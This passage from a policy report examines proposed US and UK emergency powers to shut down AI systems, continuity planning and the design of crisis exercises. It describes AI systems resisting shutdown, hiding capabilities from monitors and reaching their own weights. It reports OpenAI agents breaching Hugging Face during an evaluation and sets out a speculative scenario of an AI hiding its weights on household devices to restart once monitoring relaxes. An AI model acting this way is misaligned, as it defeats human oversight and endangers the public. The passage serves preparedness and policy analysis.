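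AI companies will often act without an order, since they also want to avoid a disaster. Legal powers matter when a company disputes the danger, has no senior staff who can be reached, or fears that customers will sue if it cuts them off. Members of Congress proposed such powers in 2026, but Congress had not passed them by the start of December. The British government rejected a similar proposal, and its broadest emergency powers come from a 2004 law that predates modern AI.

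### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that these companies can stop a system that is out of control.

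The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its developer must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that spends heavily on training but has few customers would therefore fall outside the bill, although the department could change the definitions by rule.

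The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four things has happened outside testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
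- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Three of these triggers require no harm, so officials could act early. The threshold for harm is also low. 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would each score 2 out of 5 on the British risk register's scales. But the last trigger is very broad. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner might meet it. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

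The bill lists several measures milder than a full shutdown. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Players in an exercise would have to debate which measure to use, because a hospital that relies on the system might cope with a slower service but not with losing it entirely.

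However, the Secretary could give orders only once an incident "has occurred". The milder measures are meant for a credible risk, but the Secretary could not order them on that basis alone. If an exercise opened with evaluators warning that a model was about to become dangerous, officials would have to persuade the company to act.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, by inspection if necessary. As Anadolu Agency points out, the government would have no switch of its own, so a realistic exercise needs to include company engineers. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties would reach $2 million a day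 for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That deadline is poorly suited to an emergency power, because the Secretary cannot respond to an incident without knowing about it.

### Whether the Act would cover the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, and the attack gave the bill much of its publicity. Yet the bill might not have applied to the attack, for two reasons given in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during an internal evaluation. The bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to others, and the attack involved a model that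 OpenAI had not released.

The government would have an answer to the first problem. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing". The bill does not define that phrase, so the two sides might have to argue about its meaning during an emergency.

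The drafters may not have had such a case in mind. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since evaluators need to provoke bad behaviour without triggering a federal order each time. Congress could keep that protection but limit it to conduct that stays inside the test environment. It could also extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally.

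### The FRONTIER Act

A second bipartisan bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce and cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the models have earned no money.

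The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The Secretary can act before any harm occurs, but the threatened harm must be much greater than under the Kill Switch Act.

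The Hugging Face attack might therefore be covered by neither bill. The Kill Switch Act has a low threshold but leaves out testing. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but a breach of one company's data would probably not meet its threshold. The Secretary could still argue that agents capable of such an attack might do far worse if OpenAI kept running them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, skipping the usual notice to the company if the danger were too imminent to give it. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days, and could be renewed only on new findings. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

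The deadlines leave officials little time to spare. If a company requested a hearing on the tenth day, the last one allowed, and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would expire five days later, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. An exercise that skipped ahead to day 40 would test whether the department had kept its evidence in good enough order to finish in time.

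The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that only the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. An American exercise should therefore include both departments.

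According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent body to assess their safety measures. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give officials a source of warnings independent of the company's own judgement.

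### Senator Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has focused on the period before a model's release. Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, which would require testing of the most advanced models and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Early access could help in a crisis because government specialists would already know the model. But this access is a condition of release, and officials would need other powers to act on a system that had already escaped.

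Warner's earlier bill does more for emergency planning. *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), from the senator's office, describes the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, which would direct the cybersecurity agency CISA to work with regulators and industry on up-to-date cybersecurity plans. A 2024 presidential memorandum already called for each sector's plans to be updated every two years, but Warner's office says in Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) that some are more than a decade old. That is a good reason to put the duty in law, although a legal duty can also go unmet if nobody checks.

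The American government can already intervene in some ways, including through export controls. In a letter of 4 August published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), senators including Warner questioned the administration about controls that had affected frontier AI models and that it had fully lifted on 30 June. They accepted that the security concerns may have been real but warned that "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions can do wider harm. Without a suitable emergency power, officials will be tempted to stretch other powers to fit.

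### Exercises in the bills, and their prospects in December

The Kill Switch Act contains no duty to plan or hold exercises. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such duty for the government either, although large developers would have to publish how they identify and respond to serious incidents. Warner's June bill requires plans. PolicyRisk's list of the main parts of his July bill does not include an exercise programme. Exercises would be easiest to add to the Kill Switch Act, which already requires CISA to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. CISA could include a yearly drill in those standards, and Congress could make the drill compulsory.

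All of these bills were still at an early stage at the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) shows members of both parties joining as sponsors until early October. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire and would have to be reintroduced.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties, including on incident reporting, and so could undercut the reports that California's emergency office now receives. Trahan published a revised outline in November that would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

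The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran is also a co-chair of a new cross-party AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. Caucus members would be useful participants in a tabletop exercise because they would learn which powers officials lacked and could then propose those powers.

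### The British proposal for a last-resort power

In early September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed amending Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers order an emergency shutdown, arguing that they lacked a clear legal power to do so. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he also wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres and called the powers a "vital safety net".

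An earlier amendment in the House of Commons shows in detail how such a power might work. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members, and the text appears in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials turned systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

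Sobel's amendment would also require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold "regular emergency exercises" to check that they could receive an order and carry it out safely. Of the shutdown proposals made in either country in 2026, it contains the clearest duty to hold exercises. That duty would apply to the operators but not the ministry, so the officials who give the order would need a matching one.

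The government rejected a kill switch on 11 September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson says that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also argued that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, that the AI Security Institute is already preparing for new risks, and that the bill will improve the security of data centres. It left open further "targeted interventions", provided they were proportionate.

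The first reason is true, but it is an objection to a more ambitious proposal than the one put to ministers. A power to shut down one system in a British data centre would do nothing about models elsewhere, but it would still be useful if that system were attacking British hospitals. The point about company responsibility concerns who should prevent an emergency, and leaves open what a minister should do if the company fails.

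Ministers had proposed a related power of their own a week earlier. The government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister direct providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services if these could threaten national security, even if the supplier was abroad. A minister could therefore tell a water company to disconnect a foreign AI agent, even though nobody in Britain could make the developer switch it off.

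This power would be valuable in an AI emergency, but it is deliberately slow to use. Before giving a direction, ministers must name the organisation, or its type, in regulations that both Houses approve. In urgent cases they could make the regulations at once and seek approval within 28 days. They would also normally consult the organisation and the supplier first. An exercise could show whether the regulations already covered the hospitals and utilities most likely to need a direction.

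The government's opposition was enough to block Clement-Jones's amendment at that stage, because the Lords committee examining the bill can only agree to amendments unanimously. The amendment's supporters would have to bring it back later in the bill's passage. The government later planned for AI agents and set up an AI Cabinet Committee, but these steps concerned preparation more than shutdown powers. The Cabinet Committee can settle which minister should decide on a shutdown, but it cannot give that minister the legal power to order one.

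### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, could fill part of the gap. Part 2 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event may take place outside the UK. The risk register's invented scenario, in which an AI agent disrupts hospitals and payments for weeks, would almost certainly qualify.

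The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can, with some exceptions. Ministers could probably use them to order a British data centre to disconnect a system, or to authorise officials to enter and disconnect it themselves. The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if arranging this would cause serious delay. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones.

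The Act has several limits when the source of the emergency is an AI system:

- The emergency must have begun or be about to begin. A worrying test result at a developer might not meet that condition, even if it were the best moment to intervene.
- Ministers must be satisfied that existing laws are too weak or too slow, so their lawyers would first have to rule out other powers. Officials would also have to draft the regulations during the crisis unless they had a text ready.
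- The regulations apply in the UK. They cannot compel a developer in California to hand over its logs.
- Emergency regulations cannot prepare for the emergency. They can order a data centre to isolate a system, but they cannot have made it install the equipment a year earlier.

PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, noted in evidence on the cyber bill that nothing in it required the means to disable an AI system to exist before a crisis, or required operators to have a fallback. It argued that an operator without a fallback has an incentive to keep a compromised system running, because the alternative is no service at all. The argument is sound whatever one thinks of a pause, and it also applies to ministers, who will hesitate to order a shutdown they know will close 30 hospitals.

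Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act's emergency powers even during Covid-19, when they relied on public health law and a new Act, so officials have little experience of using them. A review of the Civil Contingencies Act is due in March 2027. Before then, the Cabinet Office could draft model regulations for an AI emergency and test them in a tabletop exercise with government lawyers and a data centre operator. The exercise would give the review evidence about how many hours the process takes and which orders the Act does not authorise.

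The table compares the main powers. Only the last is in force, unless Parliament or Congress has since passed one of the others.

| Power | Who gives the order | What starts it | When it ends | Duty to hold exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident outside testing | No fixed date | None |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None listed for government |
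| Sobel's amendment (UK) | A minister | An AI-related compromise with catastrophic risk | After a review and fixes | Data centre operators |
| Directions about suppliers (UK) | A minister | Risk to national security | When a minister revokes it | None in the clause |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | The King or a senior minister | Threat of serious damage | 7 days without Parliament's approval, 30 with it | Local responders only |

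### The civil-liberties objection

A government could use the power to shut down an AI system to damage a company, cut off a service that millions use, or punish a political opponent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers routine before any emergency occurs. It is mainly concerned about American state governors, because many state laws cover any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend other laws, restrict movement and take private property. A governor could use all of these powers in the name of an AI emergency.

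Cato points to Covid-19 as a warning. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and voters in Pennsylvania limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. These limits came only after governors had used the powers, and by then the argument had become partisan. Cato wants legislators to set the rules for AI in advance:

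- An emergency should need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- Each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence, and the law should list which powers apply to AI.

The Kill Switch Act does badly by these standards. Its orders have no end date, one of its triggers covers almost any unintended goal, and the required report to Congress has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act does better because its orders expire and renewing them requires new findings, though Congress does not vote on them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act comes closest to what Cato wants because both Houses must approve the regulations within a week. Adding an expiry date to the Kill Switch Act would hinder officials little in an emergency, because they could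 renew an order that was still necessary.

Cato answers concerns about speed by saying its limits would still let a governor act in the first hours. That is right about expiry dates and votes but less convincing about independent findings, which can take days, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. A developer may be the only one with evidence at first, yet Cato does not think a company's warning should be enough without independent scrutiny.

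Legislators could resolve this by requiring more evidence for harsher measures. A developer's warning might justify a 48-hour order to preserve records and slow the system down, while a full shutdown would need an independent assessment or signs of serious harm. Exercises would help legislators choose the time limits. For example, if independent specialists repeatedly need four days to reach a finding, a 48-hour order is too short.

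### Models held abroad or already downloaded

The British government's practical objection applies to every power in the table. A national order applies to companies and data centres within the country's jurisdiction, but it cannot switch off a model that runs abroad and can do little about one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's orders extend to modified copies, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so they would not bind someone unconnected to them who has a copy on a private server.

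Britain is especially exposed because it depends heavily on American companies. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from the AI Security Institute. British officials might therefore have to respond to a model that their own specialists had never tested. Critics told ITPro that a kill switch would solve only half the problem and that British firms should rely less on foreign technology. That may be wise, but it would take years, too long to help in a near-term emergency.

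A domestic power is still useful in three kinds of case. First, the system may be running in a data centre at home. Second, if it is running abroad, the government can order domestic hospitals and utilities to disconnect from it. Third, a country that is home to a major developer can act on behalf of others, which makes American law important to British safety. None of these measures would recover copies that have already spread, so where model weights have been published or stolen, officials should plan to defend the systems that the AI might attack.

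Exercise designers can build these limits into the scenario. In the first hour, the system runs in a British data centre, and players can test a shutdown order. They then learn that a second copy is running in another country, and have to decide which British services to disconnect, whom to call in the other government, and what to ask for.

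## Keeping government running during an AI emergency

A minister who orders a data centre to disconnect an AI system needs a place to work, a way to contact the data centre and a way to prove that the order is genuine. Continuity plans are meant to provide these when a government's usual buildings and computers are unusable. Governments developed these plans for bombs, storms and epidemics, but an AI system outside anyone's control could undermine several things the plans depend on. So could the government's response, because containing such a system might mean switching off networks and power that ministries also use.

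### What a continuity plan contains

In the United States, FEMA's Federal Continuity Directive 1 tells federal agencies what to plan for. The 2017 edition required them to resume their most important work within 12 hours of activating a plan and to sustain it for up to 30 days, or until normal operations resumed. An agency begins by separating its essential functions from everything else. A benefits ministry, for example, would protect its monthly payments and let a recruitment campaign stop. A good plan settles in advance the kind of choice British officials faced during the hack of the Department for Work and Pensions.

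| Element | What it provides | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Essential functions | A short list of work that must not stop | Officials know what each function needs in order to run |
| Succession | A named person to take over, with stated powers, if a leader is dead or unreachable | Staff can tell who is really in charge |
| Alternate sites | Somewhere else to work | The second site's systems are sound |
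| Protected communications | Lines that work when ordinary ones fail | A message that arrives is genuine |
| Vital records | Copies of payment files, contracts and emergency orders | Nobody has altered the copies |
| Handover ("devolution") | Another office that takes over if headquarters is lost | The other office has not failed in the same way |
| Return ("reconstitution") | Steps for going back to normal working | Someone can tell when the danger has passed |

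The directive does not spell out the assumptions in the right-hand column, but they follow from how each arrangement works. Federal agencies have rehearsed the arrangements in Eagle Horizon, a recurring exercise in which they activate their plans and work from other sites. The exercise is a good test of whether staff can reach those sites and log in. It would teach agencies less about an AI emergency unless the organisers also gave staff reason to distrust the systems they had logged in to.

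Britain's War Books do a similar job for war. The Cold War versions listed the steps each ministry would take to move the country from peace to war. The Cabinet Office plans a national exercise for 2027 and is revising the books as part of its Home Defence Programme, which coordinates military and civilian work during "a period of international hostilities affecting the UK". Officials are also upgrading the Resilient Voice System, a crisis telecommunications network, at 47 sites and expect to upgrade another five by the end of the 2026–27 financial year.

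### Where loss of control could break the plan

Succession and protected communications both depend on people believing the right message. After an earthquake, the usual problem is that the lines are down and a deputy doesn't know whether the minister is alive. An AI system working against its operators could also send false messages. The Cabinet Office warns that realistic AI fakes are spreading false news faster and threaten trust in public institutions. It does not connect these fakes with continuity planning, but the same technique could produce a call in the minister's voice that cancels a shutdown.

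An AI system with access to an official's account could send a false order over a working telephone line, so stronger lines would not solve this problem. Officials would need a check that doesn't pass through a computer, such as printed code words or a rule that two people who know each other must meet to confirm any order to shut a system down or restart it.

Alternate sites protect against damage that stays in one place. A flood in central London won't reach an office 100 miles away, but a software fault like the CrowdStrike update can. If a ministry's main and backup offices rent the same cloud service, or use the same AI agent to maintain their computers, one failure could disable both. Handing over to a regional office has the same weakness.

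Most backups run automatically, so if an AI agent altered payment files for six days before anyone noticed, the recent backups would contain the same alterations. Officials would need a copy made before the alterations began and kept offline since, and would then have to reconstruct six days of transactions.

Plans for war and terrorism also assume an enemy. Matthews's Newsweek report, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes American plans for a major cyber emergency that keep the existing division between pursuing the attacker and helping the victims. The cause of a real disruption may be much less clear. In mid-November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States, and Microsoft and several banks also had failures within days. According to IBTimes UK's *JD Vance Says 'No Crisis' Is Coming*, the FAA was investigating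 floods of data at two sites, one of them an Arkansas radio outpost with a new router, and had not determined the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The homeland security secretary said there was no evidence of a connected cyberattack.

Those reports show that a government may have to keep working for days without knowing whether the cause of a failure is an attacker, a bad update or old equipment, though nothing in them points to AI loss of control. All-hazards planning helps with part of this, because staff can move to a backup site without knowing why the first one failed. But they may need to know the cause to choose the right backup. If an AI agent might be responsible, the best backup is one the agent cannot reach, even if it is slower and less comfortable.

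The return to normal could be the riskiest stage. Gruetzemacher imagines a contained AI system that has hidden its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when officials are reported to be relaxing their measures. This is speculation, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a system scattered across such devices might run very slowly. Still, a government that publicly announced the date of its return to normal would give such a program the signal to restart the system.

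Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until specialists have verified that the threat is gone. Leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely or replacing the equipment would be the surest remedy, but he doubts governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. An agency that had planned for 30 days without its usual network might then face months without it.

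### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

The international report's definition of loss of control covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's taxonomy treats these as separate problems. If regaining control is extremely costly, a government needs a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and then recover.

He divides the costly cases again by cause, because different causes call for different measures:

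- In an accidental case, control slips away because of how systems interact. Several AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, can interrupt the process and then reset.
- In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in force until they have verified that it is safe to lift it.

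The measures escalate from isolating a system inside a single data centre, to cutting networks and closing whole cloud regions, to shutting down power and industrial production. Gruetzemacher expects the last step to affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. A government should take it only if the AI system threatens something worse.

If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can contain the AI. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments make such cases less likely by investing in advance in physical limits that no software can get around, however capable it is. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and people could keep a physical way, which a cyberattack could not bypass, to shut down large power stations. These safeguards would make recovery possible in some cases where it otherwise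 would not be, though the damage would still be extreme, and a response plan would then be useful.

He also wants governments to become more resilient to their own containment measures. Leaders are more likely to order a network shutdown in time if they know that food will still arrive and the state can still function. Continuity planning is therefore part of the response to an AI emergency, as well as protection against its effects.

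The division is logical but close to true by definition, and Gruetzemacher has not tested the framework with data or in an exercise. Its main practical weakness is that officials would rarely know in the first days which kind of case they faced. They should try to contain even a case that looks hopeless, because they might be wrong about it. The distinction is therefore more useful to a finance ministry deciding what to build than to a duty officer responding to an emergency.

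Gruetzemacher also notes that an impossible case need not end in extinction or catastrophe. If people survived in a world they could no longer fully control, they would still need food, medicine and some form of public authority. Those needs would give governments something to plan for, but the paper does not pursue this.

The case for resilience draws on RAND research into limits that even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could not overcome. In his examples, however, Gruetzemacher assumes that systems which are secure today would withstand such an AI, and a sceptic would want evidence for that. He calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", but he also says a full programme would need significant resources and that it is unclear who could run it. Individual measures, such as manual shutdown at a power station, look more achievable than the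 exhaustive list of safeguards he wants experts to compile.

One of his suggestions would greatly extend the idea of succession. If nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, he writes, protocols may need to default to the most drastic shutdown without further orders. The sealed letters that British prime ministers leave for the commanders of nuclear submarines are a precedent. But under such a protocol, an AI system or a human attacker could cause a catastrophic shutdown just by cutting communications. A safer rule would let an official who has lost contact isolate a local system, but reserve decisions about national power supplies for people who can confirm what is happening.

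### Jackson's case for resilience

Resilience also makes sense for people who consider a full loss of control implausible. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. AI agents add speed and unpredictable behaviour to systems that already had this problem. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents", each of which might cost millions to billions of dollars but would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

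Jackson addresses governments that think of AI as a race. The country that develops advanced AI first will receive the benefits over many years but lose part of them to accidents. A country that starts later but handles accidents better could eventually come out ahead. In Jackson's illustration, the latecomer does so with costs only 5% lower.

As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the leader loses 98 of that to accidents, leaving 2. The latecomer's losses are 5% lower, so it loses 93.1 and keeps 6.9. If it starts five years late, its total passes the leader's about seven years after the leader began. But if the leader loses only 20 a year to accidents, it keeps 80 and the latecomer keeps 81, so catching up takes about 400 years.

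Jackson's argument about national advantage is therefore strongest if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more, and nobody knows whether it will. He acknowledges that resilience matters less for competition when accidents do little damage. His point that small accidents may be frequent is more useful to continuity planners. If they are, staff would use their fallback arrangements often enough to keep them working, which is hard to do with a plan reserved for a catastrophe.

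### Manual work, offline communications and an inventory

Jackson advises infrastructure operators to stay able to run their systems without AI in case the AI becomes untrustworthy. They could return to manual or older methods and use alternative communications. He accepts that these fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI system without disconnecting everyone else, which could keep a ministry in the same data centre connected.

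Governments could apply the same advice to their own work. If a ministry lost the AI agent that checks benefit claims before payment, it might not have enough trained staff to check them by hand. It could instead pay everyone the same amount as last month and correct the errors later. This is crude, but it needs only last month's list, a bank that can process it and a minister's prior agreement to accept some wrong payments.

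Communications need a fallback for complete failure as well as for poor service. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations should ask how they would make phone calls and how they would operate with no service at all. A ministry's fallback might include radios, an agreed meeting place and printed contact lists, which someone has to reprint when people change jobs. Internet telephones and mobile networks may fail together if officials shut down the underlying network to contain an AI system.

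A ministry should begin by listing the functions that rely on AI, because it cannot prepare a fallback for a dependency it has not noticed. American agencies outside defence and intelligence already publish lists of their AI uses. A continuity planner also needs to know what would stop without each use, how long the public could wait, who could do the work by hand and when they last tried to do so. A tax office might find that losing its chatbot would only lengthen queues, but losing the AI agent that maintains its payment system would stop refunds on the first day.

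Indirect dependencies are harder to find. A ministry may have bought no AI and still rely on a cloud company whose engineers use AI agents to maintain its servers. Compiling the inventory would therefore require asking suppliers about their own use of AI. The finished document would be valuable to an attacker, so the detailed version belongs on paper or on a computer with no network connection.

### The "black-level" cyberattack plan

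In late November 2026, news reports said that the United States had drawn up plans for a catastrophic "black-level" cyberattack. Matthews, who wrote the original report, makes clear that the plan is not new. The US government first published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024, and public consultation closed in February 2025. In the cybersecurity newsletter *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack*, BagheeraAltered (2026) also notes that the framework had existed for some time and attributes the renewed interest to a run of breaches and outages.

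"Black" is level five, the highest on a scale that starts at zero, and means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. In such an emergency, a coordination group would direct the federal response while intelligence officials gathered information about the threat. Matthews describes AI as a tool that helps hackers outpace defenders, and does not mention an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The arrangements in the report cover how agencies would respond to an attack, but not how they would keep working if they lost their own systems.

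Separate reports that month covered the Pentagon's FORTRESS America initiative, which aims to give military bases independent energy, reserves and hardened facilities. Some coverage said that bases were preparing to operate alone for 90 days. IBTimes UK traces that figure to an October Fox News Digital report based on Pentagon documents, and notes that the published directive contains no such requirement. Bases with their own power and supplies would be useful in an AI emergency, including one in which the government cut the electricity, but the initiative is not evidence that the Pentagon is planning for loss of control over AI.

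Vice President JD Vance called the reported preparations "basic good government" and said that the administration did not foresee a crisis, according to Anews' *No crisis coming, but we must be prepared for everything* (2026). He told friends who asked about emergency preparations that they didn't need to make any. Other governments routinely advise households to keep supplies. *JD Vance says Americans don’t need to stock up* (John, 2026) reports that Germany recommends enough for 10 days and Japan for at least three. It also cites a risk expert at Carnegie Mellon University who says that official reassurance works only to the extent that the public trusts it. Household supplies also give a government more freedom to act, because people are less likely to go hungry if it shuts down a network for a weekend.

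### What secrecy hides

It is unclear whether any continuity plan names AI loss of control. The Cabinet Office's public account of the War Books refers to conflict and threats against the UK mainland. It discusses AI separately, as a long-term risk to the economy, jobs and social trust. Officials may have shared the science department's loss-of-control scenarios with the people revising the War Books, but the minister who disclosed those scenarios did not say whether other departments had seen them.

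The American plans are also hard to judge from outside. President George W. Bush's 2007 continuity directive was public, but its annexes were classified. Gruetzemacher doubts that US continuity plans could cope with disruption on the scale he describes. His evidence is a journalist's 2017 history of the government's secret bunkers and evacuation plans, which cannot show what the plans contain now.

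Governments have good reasons for this secrecy. A published list of alternate sites, successors and emergency codes would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a backup site shares a cloud supplier with the main one, whether an exercise has ever included false orders from a trusted account, or whether anyone fixed the faults that earlier exercises exposed.

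A government could say, without revealing much, whether its continuity plans cover AI loss of control, how many essential functions have a fallback that works without AI, and when staff last used those fallbacks for a full day. People with security clearance could check the more sensitive details in private. The Cabinet Office has promised panels of outside experts to examine the government's plans for the most damaging crises, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. If the panel members have high enough clearance, the Cabinet Office could ask them to check the War Books for these weaknesses before it finishes revising the books.

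## Designing an AI crisis exercise

A government can use an exercise to test whether its lead department, draft emergency orders and backup site will work together. The result depends on what the organisers test, what happens in the scenario, who plays, what the players know, how observers judge them and what the government publishes. Organisers can learn from the AI exercises that government agencies and research institutes have held since at least 2024.

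### The plan or decision under test

When a client asks for a tabletop exercise, Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the technology company Booz Allen, asks why. Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that a client gives a useful answer by naming a weakness, such as a poor plan for crisis communications. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that many people hold an exercise only because they have heard it is a good idea. They end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" and have nothing to measure afterwards.

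The purpose of an AI crisis exercise depends on whether the government has a plan. If it has none, organisers can put people through a simulated crisis and record what they wish they had. If it has a draft, they can test it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did both in turn. In June 2024 it ran the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident that involved an AI-enabled system. The lessons contributed to a playbook for government and industry. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft of that playbook. A ministry without a plan could follow the same sequence.

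The most fully documented exploratory exercise is a RAND scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. The organisers wanted to know which judgements the players struggled with, which capabilities they lacked and which plans needed writing. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, so the team could repeat it with new people. This "Day After" method is decades old. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of an earlier version, revised each time, in the first half of 1995. The centre has run hundreds of AI simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

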